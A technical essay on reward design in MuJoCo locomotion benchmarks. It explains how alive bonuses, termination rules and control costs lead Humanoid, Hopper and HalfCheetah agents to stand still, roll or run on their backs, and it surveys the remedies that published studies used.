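With a discount factor of 0.99, the fall-risk inequality gives a break-even speed of nearly 4 metres per second for a Humanoid with a 1% risk of falling per step, and 0.4 metres per second if the risk is 0.1%. But some algorithms add up an episode's rewards without discounting, and then even the safer gait may score less than standing still. With a 0.1% risk per step, a Humanoid stays up for 632 of the 1,000 steps on average. At 2 metres per second it scores about 4,740, less than it would get for standing still. It would have to reach 2.3 metres per second to break even.

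Unlike the Ant, the Humanoid can't collect its bonus by going limp. Its torso starts 1.4 metres above the ground and the episode ends when it drops below 1 metre, so the agent has to learn to balance. It has a strong incentive to do so, because every extra step upright earns 5 points, while random actions incur an average control cost of only 0.09 points per step. The bonus becomes a problem once the agent can stand, because its first attempts at walking will probably make it fall.

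### Random search finds a way to stand

Mania, Guy and Recht introduced ARS (Augmented Random Search), the algorithm that stood still on the tasks with a survival bonus, in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. They wanted the simplest method that could solve the standard locomotion tasks, so they didn't use neural networks. Their policy is a single matrix, M, which multiplies the observation to give the action. For the Humanoid of that time, with 376 observations and 17 actions, M holds 6,392 numbers.

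ARS begins with every entry in M at zero. In each round it draws N random directions δ, each a table of the same size as M. For each direction it runs one episode with M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and records the two returns, r₊ and r₋. It then updates the policy:

new M = M + α/(Nσ) × the sum of (r₊ − r₋) × δ over all N directions

Here α is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the returns in that round. M moves towards δ if adding δ scored better than subtracting it, and away from δ otherwise. Dividing by σ matters because a small change to a good policy can make the Humanoid fall early, which makes the returns vary widely. Without the division, the updates after 300 rounds would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

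For the Humanoid, Mania and colleagues used 230 directions, or 460 episodes per round. They also had to rescale each observation by its running mean and standard deviation, because otherwise they could not train a linear policy for this body at all. (Another version of ARS uses only the best-scoring directions in each update, but their chosen Humanoid settings kept all 230.)

According to Mania and colleagues, the search settles on standing still because it has to pass through policies that fall early to find walking, and the bonus discourages this. If a change to M makes a standing Humanoid lurch forward at 1 metre per second and fall after 200 steps, the return drops by 3,750 points and the update pushes M away from the change. Without the bonus, the same change raises the return by about 250 points, so the update pushes M towards it.

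Although they subtracted the bonus during training, they put it back for evaluation, so other researchers could compare the published scores with their own.

The best Humanoid policy averaged 11,600 points, the highest score its developers knew of in the literature. With the current weights, at least 6,600 of those points must come from speed, which requires an average of 5.3 metres per second over a full episode. Running that fast therefore scores more than twice as many points as standing still under the original reward. The stationary policies were stuck in a local optimum, and removing the alive bonus during training let the search escape it.

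### One-legged hops and low thresholds

ARS was fast enough for Mania and colleagues to repeat the training with 100 random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. On a machine with 48 processors, the median Humanoid run took 21 minutes to reach 6,000 points. About 70% of runs succeeded on every task except the Walker2D, where 20% did.

On the seeds where training was slow, some Humanoids learned peculiar gaits. One hopped on a single leg, another walked backwards, and another moved in a swirling motion. The backward walker presumably had its back to the direction of travel, since moving in the negative direction loses points.

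Mania and colleagues discuss these gaits as locally optimal behaviours. That is right if the task is to move forward as fast as possible, since faster gaits existed and scored higher. But the reward depends on forward movement, torso height and effort, not on which way the figure faces or how many legs it uses. A fast hop on one leg would score higher than an ordinary human walk, so the reward is misspecified for a designer who wanted the walk.

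The size of the bonus also affects how researchers judge success. They often compare algorithms by counting the episodes each needs to reach a threshold score. For the Humanoid, Gu and colleagues used a threshold of 2,500, and Rajeswaran and colleagues used 5,280. Mania and colleagues objected that neither threshold measures locomotion well. A Humanoid passes 2,500 by standing for just over half an episode. It can also score more than 5,000 by standing for most of an episode and falling forward at the end.

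To reach 5,280, an agent that stays up for the whole episode needs 280 points beyond the bonus. That takes 3.4 metres of travel in 15 seconds, or at most 6.6 metres if the agent uses maximum torque throughout. Mania and colleagues instead chose a threshold of 6,000, which earlier work on evolution strategies had also used. Reaching it requires at least 12 metres of travel, or an average of 0.8 metres per second. An agent can't reach it by standing still, although the bonus still supplies five-sixths of the points.

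Mania and colleagues guessed that the large alive bonus was meant to help train stochastic policies, which choose their actions partly at random. An agent with such a policy keeps making small accidental movements even after it has learned to stand, and some of them may lead to a step. An ARS policy always gives the same action for the same observation, so once the agent stands still, nothing disturbs it.

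The guess is reasonable, but Schulman and colleagues gave a different reason for their 2015 offsets, which was to keep a robot from learning to end its episode to avoid penalties. The Humanoid would need far less than 5 points for that. Ignoring contact forces, a bonus of 0.3 would exceed the largest possible control cost.

### Later searches and their remedies

Other researchers who searched over policy parameters soon ran into the same problem. *ClipUp* (2020), which introduced a rule for controlling the size of each update in such searches, reports that agents on the Walker2D and Humanoid kept standing still to collect the bonus. After the researchers removed the bonus, both their method and the one they compared it with scored over 6,000 on the Humanoid, in 30 runs each.

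Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) ran into the same problem in *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*. On the Humanoid, their policies stood still until the episode ended, so the researchers subtracted the 5-point alive bonus from the reward at every step. Their method, NuEMT, uses neuroevolution, which adjusts a neural network's weights by random variation and selection. It trains on short and full-length episodes at the same time and transfers what works in the short ones to the full-length ones.

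Their results show that removing the bonus does not guarantee walking. After 40 million training steps without the bonus, NuEMT averaged 345 points over 20 runs, and OpenAI-ES, the evolution strategy it builds on, averaged 137. At 83 points per metre, ignoring effort, these scores correspond to travelling about 4 and 1.6 metres. The OpenAI-ES agents all fell early. Removing the bonus stopped the agents from standing still, but within this training budget they did not learn to stay upright while moving.

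Zhang and colleagues report removing the bonus only for the Humanoid. On the Walker2D, which has a smaller bonus, OpenAI-ES still improved, averaging 1,605 points after 25 million steps and 3,871 after 50 million.

*EvoTorch* (2023), which introduced a software library for evolutionary search, used a bonus that changes during the episode. The Humanoid gets no bonus for the first 400 steps (six seconds). The bonus then rises steadily to 10 points at step 700 and stays there. An agent that falls in the first six seconds receives only its forward reward minus its costs, so the search can favour clumsy movement over standing. Agents that walk for longer have a strong incentive not to fall.

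Over a full episode, this schedule gives 4,500 points, nearly as many as the standard bonus. An agent that learned to balance for 15 seconds before it learned to walk could therefore still get stuck. The remedy depends on the agent learning to walk first, as the EvoTorch researchers intended.

Users can still simply remove the alive bonus in current software. The version of ARS in SB3-Contrib, an open collection of training algorithms, has a setting that adds a constant to every reward to cancel alive bonuses. A user can enter −5 for the Humanoid without changing the task itself.

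A search over parameters does not always get stuck when the bonus is present. In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) compared several such methods on the standard tasks. They describe the Humanoid's reward as including the usual bonus for not falling. OpenAI-ES averaged 5,661 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1,399. That average would fit a slow walk of about half a metre per second, but the spread is so large that some agents may have run while others stood or fell.

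### Three bonuses for the same walker

None of these studies varied only the size of a constant bonus. Reda and colleagues did so with the Walker2D in PyBullet, a free physics simulator with its own versions of the standard robots. They trained it with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, using ten random seeds for each experiment. They scored all the policies without the bonus, so a larger bonus could not raise a policy's score by itself.

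The training algorithm was TD3, which uses one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate the discounted future reward of an action in a given situation. Training adjusts the first network to choose actions with higher estimates. TD3 explores by adding a small random disturbance to each action.

The default bonus of 1 clearly gave the best scores. With no bonus the walker fell forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced without taking a step. Reda and colleagues concluded that some bonus was necessary, because TD3 had too much difficulty discovering a basic walk without one.

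Early in training, falling forward can look like a good strategy because it produces speed immediately. The fall gives up later rewards, but the policy hasn't yet found the gait that would earn them. Without a bonus, standing is a poor alternative because the PyBullet reward also penalizes effort, unnecessary collisions and bending joints close to their limits. A bonus of 1 rewards the walker for each timestep it stays upright, even before it has learned to move forward.

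Without a bonus, the walkers fell because training got stuck, not because the reward was wrong. Reda and colleagues scored every policy on the reward without a bonus, and the policies trained with a bonus of 1 scored higher than the falling walkers, which had trained on that very reward. Walking was therefore the better behaviour even without a bonus, but TD3 had failed to find it.

The case for a bonus of 5 is less direct, because the comparison would need scores that include the larger bonus. Elsewhere in the paper, TD3 averaged 2,459 points on the default Walker2D task. Assuming that score includes the default bonus of 1, a policy that stays up for N steps would gain another 4N points with a bonus of 5, and would beat a motionless walker's 5,000 if N exceeded 635. A policy that fell sooner would have needed at least about 3.9 points per step to score 2,459. A fast but fragile gait could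 do that, though a slower walker that stayed up longer seems more likely.

Reda and colleagues describe both failures as local optima. They also write that with too large a bonus the algorithm "exploits the survival bonus reward", which sounds more like a misspecified reward. The first description fits the arithmetic better if agents that walk can stay up for most of an episode. If they can't, standing is the best available behaviour under a bonus of 5.

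### Joints that hold a pose

The same paper shows that the risk of getting stuck also depends on how the policy controls the joints. In most benchmarks the policy sets torques. A torque that holds a leg in place at one moment may move it the next, so standing requires continual corrections. Many robots and animated characters instead use position control, in which the policy chooses a target angle and a simple controller calculates the torque:

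torque = −k₁ × (current angle − target angle) − k₂ × joint speed

The constants k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly the controller pulls the joint towards its target and how strongly it damps the motion. In Reda and colleagues' experiments, the policy set new targets 60 times per second, and the controller updated the torques five times per target update.

With position control, a policy can keep the robot standing by outputting the same target angles at every step. A neural network can easily learn a constant output, and the alive bonus rewards it for staying upright. Reda and colleagues found that training with position control was more likely to get stuck this way than training with torques. Among their tasks, the problem was worst in Walker2D.

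They solved the problem without changing the bonus. For the first 180,000 steps of training, they started the Walker2D in a wider variety of poses, drawing each joint angle from a range 30% as wide as the joint's full range. Then they returned to the usual, nearly identical starting poses. They also doubled the random noise in the actions for position-controlled robots. A fixed set of target angles probably can't keep the walker upright from so many starting poses, so the walker has to learn to move its legs. It learned a gait under the same reward, which suggests that standing still was again a local optimum.

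Position control often sped up early learning, but some of the final policies scored lower than those trained with torque control. Reda and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks suit torque control better because their designers tuned the rewards and starting poses for it.

### Why the two remedies differ

Mania and colleagues removed the bonus and their ARS agents learned to walk, but when Reda and colleagues removed it, their TD3 agents fell. The two experiments also used different simulators and reward formulas, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Still, the differences in how ARS and TD3 learn would account for the different results.

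ARS compares the total returns of whole episodes. Without the bonus, the return is roughly proportional to the distance travelled, minus the control cost. A policy that takes two steps before falling scores higher than one that takes a single step, so the search can improve gradually without a reward for staying up. With the bonus, a Humanoid that falls at the start of an episode misses out on almost 5,000 points, and ARS counts all of them because it does not discount future rewards.

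TD3 estimates how good each action is and discounts future rewards. It has to learn from scattered experience that leaning too far now will prevent walking later. If the agent has never walked, its experience contains little evidence that staying up is worthwhile, and a bonus provides that evidence on every step. Discounting also limits how much future bonus the agent loses by falling. With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is at most 99 points for TD3, compared with almost 1,000 for ARS on the Walker2D.

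How each method explores also matters. ARS tries different policies but runs each one without random actions, so it never samples what might follow an accidental stumble in the middle of an episode. TD3 adds noise to individual actions, which makes the agent stand less still but also makes it more likely to fall, and a bonus helps teach it to recover. Mania and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the bonus.

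Pagliuca and colleagues found more generally that a reward tuned for reinforcement learning may not suit an evolution strategy, and vice versa. They compared OpenAI-ES with PPO, which, like TD3, varies individual actions. They concluded that earlier comparisons between the two classes of algorithm were biased because the reward favoured one of them. The training results that Mania and colleagues collected may include an example of this bias. After a million steps on the Walker2D, PPO had reached about 3,500 points and ARS only 894, although ARS reached 11,389 with more training. The alive bonus may have contributed to PPO's early lead, but the algorithms and policies differed in many other ways.

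### The bonus with newer algorithms

*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lowered the Humanoid's bonus from 5 to 2 because it dominated the other terms. That reduces the return for standing through an episode to 2,000 points, the equivalent of 24 metres of travel. The researchers reported that the change did not affect convergence on the ordinary Humanoid task for SAC, an algorithm that earns extra reward for varying its actions. This suggests that SAC is less sensitive to the bonus than ARS, although the paper tests only a reduction to 2 and describes the result in a single sentence.

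*LPPG-RL* (2025) trained PPO on the Humanoid with the default weights and reported each reward term separately. After 7 million steps, the agent earned 571 points from the bonus and 62 from forward movement, averaged over five seeds. At 5 points per step, it stayed up for only about 114 steps, or 1.7 seconds, and travelled about three-quarters of a metre. It had not yet learned to stand still, so the experiment can't show whether PPO would have stopped improving once it had.

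The paper's own method, LPPG-PPO, ranks the terms instead of adding them, with staying up first, then moving forward, then saving effort. It earned 543 points from the bonus and 108 from forward movement. That was 74% more forward reward than PPO earned, but the total scores were almost the same, at 624 and 620. The researchers concluded that the default reward should give forward movement a higher weight. That might help, but Humanoids trained with either method fell within two seconds, so their first problem was balance.

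The rule that ends an episode after a fall also limits which behaviours an agent can discover. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unexpected solutions found by AI systems, discusses a humanoid from Batra and colleagues (2024) that walked without using its feet. The usual height limit saves computing time and makes training more stable, but it also rules out working solutions like this one. In the Gymnasium Humanoid, an agent that crawled quickly with its torso below 1 metre would lose both its alive bonus and the rest of its episode. The forward reward alone does not require the agent to stay upright, so the height limit helps to define the task as upright walking.

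## The Hopper with and without an alive bonus

The Hopper is the clearest example of how much a task depends on its rule about falling, because researchers use two versions that treat a fall differently. Gym's version gives an alive bonus of 1 per step and ends the episode when the torso sinks too low or tilts too far. The version in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of MuJoCo tasks, has no separate alive bonus. A Hopper that falls there receives no reward until it gets up, and the episode continues to step 1,000 whether or not it does.

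### The suite's formulas

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, warned that it is surprisingly easy to write a task that agents can solve with a very different strategy from the intended one. They therefore tested several learning algorithms on their tasks and revised each task until at least one algorithm solved it correctly. They also kept each step's reward between 0 and 1 (except in one linear control problem), so a full episode of 1,000 steps scores at most 1,000. No state ends a Hopper episode, and an algorithm should treat the stop at step 1,000 as a truncation.

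The rewards use a function called tolerance, which returns 1 when a quantity lies within a chosen range. Outside that range, it either drops to 0 immediately or declines over a margin that the designer sets.

The Hopper has two tasks, standing and hopping. Let h be the height of the torso above the foot, and let U be 1 when h is between 0.6 and 2 metres and 0 otherwise. In the suite's code, the tolerance functions work out to

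stand reward = U × (1 − (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄²)/20)

hop reward = U × v/2, with v/2 held between 0 and 1

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second and a₁ to a₄ are the motor commands, each between −1 and 1. The suite's Hopper has one more joint than Gym's. ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.hopper* documents a port of the task to another simulator and lists the same two constants, a standing height of 0.6 and a hopping speed of 2. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) uses the same kind of product for its own Hopper, with a minimum height of 0.7.

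In the stand task, full effort from all four motors reduces the reward by a fifth. Effort enters as a multiplier, so it can never make the reward negative. A Hopper on the floor therefore loses no reward by moving randomly, whereas an untrained Ant does. The hop task has no control cost.

Neither formula has a term for tilt. Gym's Hopper can lean about 11 degrees before its episode ends, while the suite's can lean much further as long as its torso stays high enough above its foot.

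### Why multiply?

The hop task multiplies U by the speed term, so the Hopper earns reward only when it is up and moving forward at the same time. If the task averaged the two terms instead, a Hopper that stood still would earn 0.5 on every step, and so would one that rolled along the floor at 2 metres per second. Either could finish with 500 of 1,000 points while doing only half of the task.

Multiplying the standing and speed terms gives the Hopper less guidance early in training than averaging them would. An average would rise by 0.5 as soon as the Hopper got up, but the product stays at zero until it also moves forward. The starting pose adds to the difficulty, because the suite's Hopper starts in a random configuration, whereas Gym's starts nearly upright, with its torso at 1.25 m. ManiSkill's port of the suite's Hopper randomly rotates it by up to half a turn either way and randomizes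 its joint angles, so it may have to get up before it can earn any reward.

Once the Hopper is up, however, standing still is not a local optimum. The fall-risk inequality requires a gait to gain more per step than a multiple of the alive bonus. The hop task gives no reward for standing, so that multiple is zero, and even a clumsy lurch forward scores higher than standing, however likely it is to end in a fall.

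Scores in the hop task are also easier to interpret than Gym's, because the Hopper earns points only when it moves forward. A Hopper that scores 500 could have stayed up for the whole episode while moving at 1 metre per second, or for half of it at 2 metres per second.

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) puts the best results of recent algorithms at roughly 500. Any score below 800 is suboptimal by the suite's rule of thumb. The speed target doesn't look especially demanding compared with Gym's Hopper. The Farama Foundation sets the threshold for solving that task at 3,800 points, which requires an average of 2.8 metres per second over a full episode. A gait that fast would score close to 1,000 under the suite's formula, although the suite's Hopper has a different body and might not be able to reach that speed.

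### The same algorithms on three Hoppers

Voelcker and colleagues tested whether an algorithm that can make one version of the Hopper hop can also do so with another. They used SAC, which gives the agent extra reward for varying its actions, and two model-based methods that build on it, MBPO and ALM. Both methods learn to predict how the body will respond to an action and use the predictions in training. MBPO, for example, adds short sequences of simulated steps from its learned model to the agent's real experience.

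Each algorithm trained on Gym's Hopper, on the same Hopper with early termination switched off, and on the suite's Hopper, with 30 random seeds. (The fourth algorithm in the study, DIAYN, learns without a task reward, so a score can't measure its success.)

| Algorithm | Gym | Gym without termination | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Solved the task | About the same return | Struggled |
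| MBPO | As good as SAC or better | Struggled | No reward |
| ALM | As good as SAC or better | About the same return | No reward |

From results on Gym's Hopper, a researcher would conclude that learning a model helps, or at least does no harm, but results on the suite's Hopper suggest the opposite. Voelcker and colleagues could not get good results from MBPO or ALM on the suite, either with the settings they used on every version or with some moderate tuning.

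The suite lacks early termination, which keeps a learner from spending most of its training time on the floor. But removing early termination from Gym's Hopper hurt only MBPO. SAC and ALM still earned about as much as before, yet both did badly on the suite, so something else must account for most of their drop. Possible causes include the extra joint, the random starting poses and the product in the reward, but the experiment changed these all at once, so it can't separate their effects. The starting poses and the product seem especially likely to matter together, since an agent that starts on the floor may go a long time without any reward to learn from.

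In *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that MBPO's failure on the suite's Hopper was part of a much broader pattern. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) reports that, in their experiments, MBPO and ALM consistently beat the algorithms they build on in six Gym tasks but did no better than an untrained policy in seven of the suite's fifteen tasks. Neither errors in the learned model nor extensive tuning explained the failures. Without training on simulated steps, MBPO is just SAC, so Barkley and Fridovich-Keil blamed those steps for its failures.

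Other algorithms, including TD-MPC2, which is also model-based, reach about 500 points with the same reward formula. A moving Hopper therefore scores far higher than one on the floor, so a misspecified reward does not explain why MBPO and ALM failed to find the better behaviour.

### Rolling at the right speed

The Hopper may move differently with and without termination even if its returns are similar, because Gym's forward reward depends on the torso's forward speed, whatever its posture. The table gives the reward per step for three behaviours, ignoring the tiny control cost. It counts a rolling Hopper as never upright, although the Hopper would pass through an upright position once per turn.

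| Rules | Standing still | Hopping at 2 m/s | Rolling at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1 | 3 | Episode ends |
| Gym without termination, bonus only while healthy | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gym without termination, bonus on every step | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Control Suite, hop task | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a user switches termination off in the current version of Gym's Hopper, hopping still earns more reward than rolling at the same speed, because only a healthy robot gets the bonus. But a Hopper that rolls at 3 metres per second then earns as much as one that hops at 2. If the bonus continues after a fall, the reward doesn't depend on whether the robot rolls or hops. Voelcker and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for remaining healthy, which suggests that staying upright still earned some extra reward in their modified version. But they compared returns and did not report how the Hoppers moved.

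Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019), in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, examined how agents moved when they learned continuously, without new episodes or resets, even after a fall. The agents had to match a target speed. Without a termination signal, the Hopper rolled and the Ant wiggled, and both could reach the same speeds as with a normal gait. Lu and colleagues considered these movements neither meaningful nor difficult.

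The observation is a brief remark in an appendix, without measurements, but for the Hopper it is what one would expect from the reward. If only speed is rewarded, a roll scores the same as an equally fast hop, and rolling needs no balance. The Ant's wiggling is harder to explain, because the standard Ant's termination rule barely restricts its posture.

To get recognisable gaits back, Lu and colleagues added posture to the reward. With a target speed of v\* and a torso height of z, their Hopper's reward amounts to

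reward = v\* − |v − v\*| − 5 × (z − 1.8)² − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

A motionless Hopper with its torso 0.1 m above the ground loses about 14.5 points per step through the height term. The target speed was between 1 and 3 metres per second, so matching it perfectly could recover at most 3 of those points. PPO, the least successful algorithm on this Hopper, averaged about −14 points per step, roughly the score for lying on the floor.

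*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) also includes posture in its Hopper's reward, with separate terms for the height and angle of the torso. If the torso sinks Δ metres below a reference height, the penalty is 200Δ², so a 15 cm drop subtracts as much reward as a speed of 4.5 metres per second adds. The episode still ends if the torso falls very low. A smooth penalty presumably suits the method better than a sudden stop, because the method calculates how small changes in the actions would change the reward.

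### How much of the task is in the termination rule?

Based on the rewards in the table, a Gym Hopper that hops at 2 metres per second forever has a discounted return of about 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 points, with a discount factor of 0.99. Under the standard rules, a fall reduces its future return from 300 to zero. Without termination, and with the bonus given only while the Hopper is healthy, a fallen Hopper could keep rolling at the same speed and earn 200 points. The alive bonus therefore accounts for 100 of the 300 points lost in a fall, and the termination rule accounts for the other 200.

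At 4 metres per second, the Hopper loses 500 points by falling, 400 of them due to termination. The alive bonus accounts for 100 points at any speed, so the preference for staying upright depends more on termination at higher speeds. These figures assume that a fallen Hopper can roll as fast as it could hop. If it can only lie still, it loses just as many points without termination as with it, unless it can get up again.

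In the suite, the reward alone makes staying up better than falling, since the product is zero whenever the torso is too low. A Hopper that falls and gets up after 50 steps loses 50 steps of reward and can carry on, whereas in Gym it would lose the rest of the episode.

A researcher who turns off termination in Gym to make training more realistic, or to let the robot practise getting up, therefore also changes which behaviours score well. Doing so may remove two-thirds of the penalty for falling at 2 metres per second, even though the reward formula looks the same.

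### Skills without a task reward

With DIAYN (short for "Diversity Is All You Need"), there is no task reward to favour an upright posture, so only the termination rule can do so. The method tries to learn a set of distinct behaviours, or skills. In each episode the policy receives a randomly chosen skill number, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to identify that number from the states the agent visits. The reward on each step is

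log q − log p

where q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing that skill by chance. With 20 equally likely skills, p is 1/20. If the discriminator is certain and correct, the agent earns log 20, or about 3 points per step. If it can only guess, the agent earns zero.

For a skill that the discriminator can recognise, DIAYN's reward works much like an alive bonus. Under Gym's rules, the reward stops when the Hopper falls, so the agent has a reason to stay up even though this isn't an explicit objective. In the original experiments, which used Gym's Hopper with early termination, DIAYN produced a variety of moving skills.

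Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the suite's Hopper, again with 20 skills, and published image sequences of eight of them from one run. In almost all of these, the Hopper folded into a contorted pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Few people would call holding a pose a skill, but the poses were mostly different, so the discriminator could easily tell them apart and DIAYN did well by its own objective.

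This is probably because the Hopper can hold many stable poses while lying on the floor. Gym's rule allows only poses with the torso high and nearly vertical, which a one-legged body has trouble holding for long. Moving may then be the easier way to make skills distinguishable.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate termination. The suite's Hopper also has an extra joint and different starting poses. Voelcker and colleagues used their own implementation of DIAYN and judged the skills by eye. Running DIAYN on Gym's Hopper with termination switched off, as they did with the other three algorithms, would have been a better test.

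### A knee that bends the wrong way

Neither version of the Hopper has a reward term for hopping. Both versions reward forward speed and an upright posture, which a one-legged body can hardly achieve together without hopping. The design of the body therefore partly specifies the gait, and changing the body can make a new reward term necessary.

Asai, Noda and Morimoto (2025), in *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions*, encountered this with a one-legged robot modelled on Gym's Hopper. They were studying whether springy, muscle-like joints make a robot easier to control. MuJoCo's joint limits are slightly soft, so they removed them to keep the agent from exploiting that softness to move. Without the limits, the knee could bend backwards.

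They added a knee term to the reward to prevent what they call "back knee locomotion". It subtracts 0.1 points if the knee is bent the wrong way throughout a control step, and proportionally less if it is bent that way for only part of the step. The other terms are modified versions of Gym's. The alive bonus is 1 while the torso is between 0.9 and 2.1 m high and its tilt is between −15 and 30 degrees. The forward reward peaks at 1 point at a target speed of 1 metre per second, and the control cost is 0.000002 times the sum of the squared torques.

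A perfect step therefore earns nearly 2 points, and the knee penalty takes away at most 5% of that. The penalty can still determine which of two gaits scores higher if both stay up, because both receive the same alive bonus. To make up for the penalty, a backward-kneed gait would have to keep 0.1 metres per second closer to the target speed, or reduce the sum of the squared torques by 50,000 (in newton-metres squared). That is the square of about 224 newton-metres, a large torque for one joint. But if the backward knee made the robot more stable, staying up about 5% longer would make up for the penalty.

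The trained robots tended to keep their legs fairly straight, especially with the muscle-like controllers. Asai and colleagues explain that a straight leg needs less torque, which improves the score, while the knee term discourages the leg from bending past straight. They did not report training without the knee term, so its effect remains unmeasured. MotrixLab's *Single-Leg Hopping Robot*, a version of the suite's task, also includes a knee term and a contact term.

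Asai and colleagues needed more reward terms for a two-legged robot. They rewarded each step in which one leg passed the other and subtracted up to 0.5 points while both legs were off the ground. With full sensor readings, the main successful controllers learned to alternate the robot's legs. But when the policy no longer received the actual joint angles, some robots kept one leg in front of the other and moved them like the front and hind legs of a four-legged animal. These robots still walked, but without earning the reward for passing steps.

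## The HalfCheetah, which has a control cost but no alive bonus

The HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with a torso, a front leg and a back leg. It has six motorised joints, and its reward has only two terms:

reward = v − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

The Farama Foundation's version of the HalfCheetah has no alive bonus and never ends an episode early, so a fall reduces the reward only by slowing the cheetah down. This makes the HalfCheetah useful for studying the control cost by itself.

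### A penalty that matters less at speed

At full torque on all six joints, the control cost is 0.6 points per step. The table compares this with the forward reward at three speeds. If a runner at full torque reduces every torque by 10%, the control cost falls by 0.114 points per step, so its total reward rises only if it slows down by less than the percentage in the last column.

| Speed | Share of the forward reward that full torque takes away | Reward left per step | Largest slowdown worth accepting for 10% less torque |
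|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 60% | 0.4 | 11.4% |
| 5 m/s | 12% | 4.4 | 2.3% |
| 10 m/s | 6% | 9.4 | 1.1% |

A fast runner therefore has little reason to save effort. But an untrained agent that samples each action uniformly from −1 to 1 gets nowhere and loses an average of 0.2 points per step to the control cost. This adds up to −200 over an episode, while a motionless cheetah scores 0. As with the Ant, every small reduction in torque raises the score, so the agent can learn to move less before it learns to run.

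The pressure is weak compared with the Ant's, where the same random actions lose 1.33 points per step. A step lasts 0.05 seconds, so moving forward just 1 centimetre per step offsets the control cost of the cheetah's random actions. That may be why the best-known failures on this robot involve moving strangely rather than standing still.

The small control cost also makes scores easy to convert into speeds. It can't exceed 600 points in a 1,000-step episode, so a score of 7,622 means an average speed between 7.6 and 8.2 metres per second. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an automated search over training set-ups that raised the score from 3,512 to 7,622. The last improvement, from 6,242 points, came from making the SAC algorithm explore more. At least 780 of the 1,380 points it added must have come from extra speed, because a lower control cost could have added at most 600.

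### Running on its back

A score shows how fast the cheetah moved but not whether it was upright. Irpan's essay includes a video of a HalfCheetah that had learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that falling forward during random movements earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward every time. Then one burst of force produced a backflip that earned slightly more, and the policy learned to do that too. Once the cheetah was regularly landing on its back, learning to push itself along from there was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

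The reward rises at each of these stages. It depends only on horizontal speed and the six torques, not on the torso's angle or height or which parts of the body touch the ground. A cheetah that slides on its back at 3 metres per second therefore earns as much as one that runs at that speed with the same torques. The Hopper's termination rule would have ended the episode at the first fall.

Irpan treats the gait as a local optimum, and *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) has better evidence for that view. It compared several ways of exploring with DDPG, a forerunner of TD3. With every method, the agent soon learned to flip onto its back and "wiggle" forward. Only agents with parameter noise, which randomly changes the weights of the policy network instead of the individual actions, moved on from this gait, and they earned significantly higher returns. Another gait therefore earned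 more reward than the wiggle, but most of the agents failed to find it.

That ranking depends on this body, though, and the formula doesn't guarantee it. A different body might slide faster than it runs. Even with the standard body, the fastest gaits seem to be close to a fall. *GEP-PG* (2018) reports that a cheetah that runs too fast may fall, so performance drops suddenly near the optimum. In *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020), the cheetah tended to turn upside down as its speed increased. The researchers gave more weight to the torso's inclination in the reward and stopped the run when the tilt passed 90 degrees.

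If a stopping rule were added without changing the reward, an agent early in training that loses 0.2 points per step would score better by tipping over and ending the episode. Schulman and colleagues added an offset to their walking tasks to prevent this. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead labelled a cheetah on its back as being in an irreversible state, and put it upright again only when the agent requested a reset.

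*FlowOpt Policy* (2026) relies on penalties alone. Its objective subtracts 3 times the square of the torso's pitch in radians, and 5 times the square of any distance the torso sinks below a line 0.3 metres under its resting height. A cheetah leaning by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, loses 0.03 points per step. An upside-down cheetah has a pitch of π and loses about 30 points per step, which no plausible speed could make up.

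### Why the best torque is often the largest

The HalfCheetah's reward leaves open both its posture and how it uses its motors. A bang-bang controller runs each motor only at full torque, in one direction or the other. Engineers have known since the 1950s that such a controller can be the fastest way to reach a goal. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) asked why trained agents so often behave like one.

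Their explanation uses a simplified model with one motor. Suppose the state s of the body changes at the rate f(s) + g(s) × a, where a is the action, and the agent maximises the total over time of r(s) − c(a), where r is the reward for the state and c the cost of effort. By a classic result, Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best action at every moment is the one that maximises

k × a − c(a)

Here k is the future reward that one more unit of torque would add at that moment. It depends on the state but not on a, because torque appears in the equation of motion only multiplied by g(s). The form of the best action then depends on the control cost.

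| Cost of effort | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | 1 if k is positive, −1 if k is negative |
| Absolute value of a | 0 if k is between −1 and 1, otherwise full torque in the direction of k |
| w × a² | k/(2w), or full torque if that would exceed the limit |

With no control cost, k × a is a straight line, which is highest at one of its ends, so half torque is never better than both extremes. A squared cost turns the line into a curve whose peak can lie anywhere between the limits. Seyde and colleagues treat the case w = 1, but the same calculation works for the benchmarks' weights. The best torque reaches its limit once k exceeds 2w, so a small control cost still leaves many torques at their limits. This threshold is 1 for the Ant, 0.2 for the HalfCheetah and 0.002 for the Hopper.

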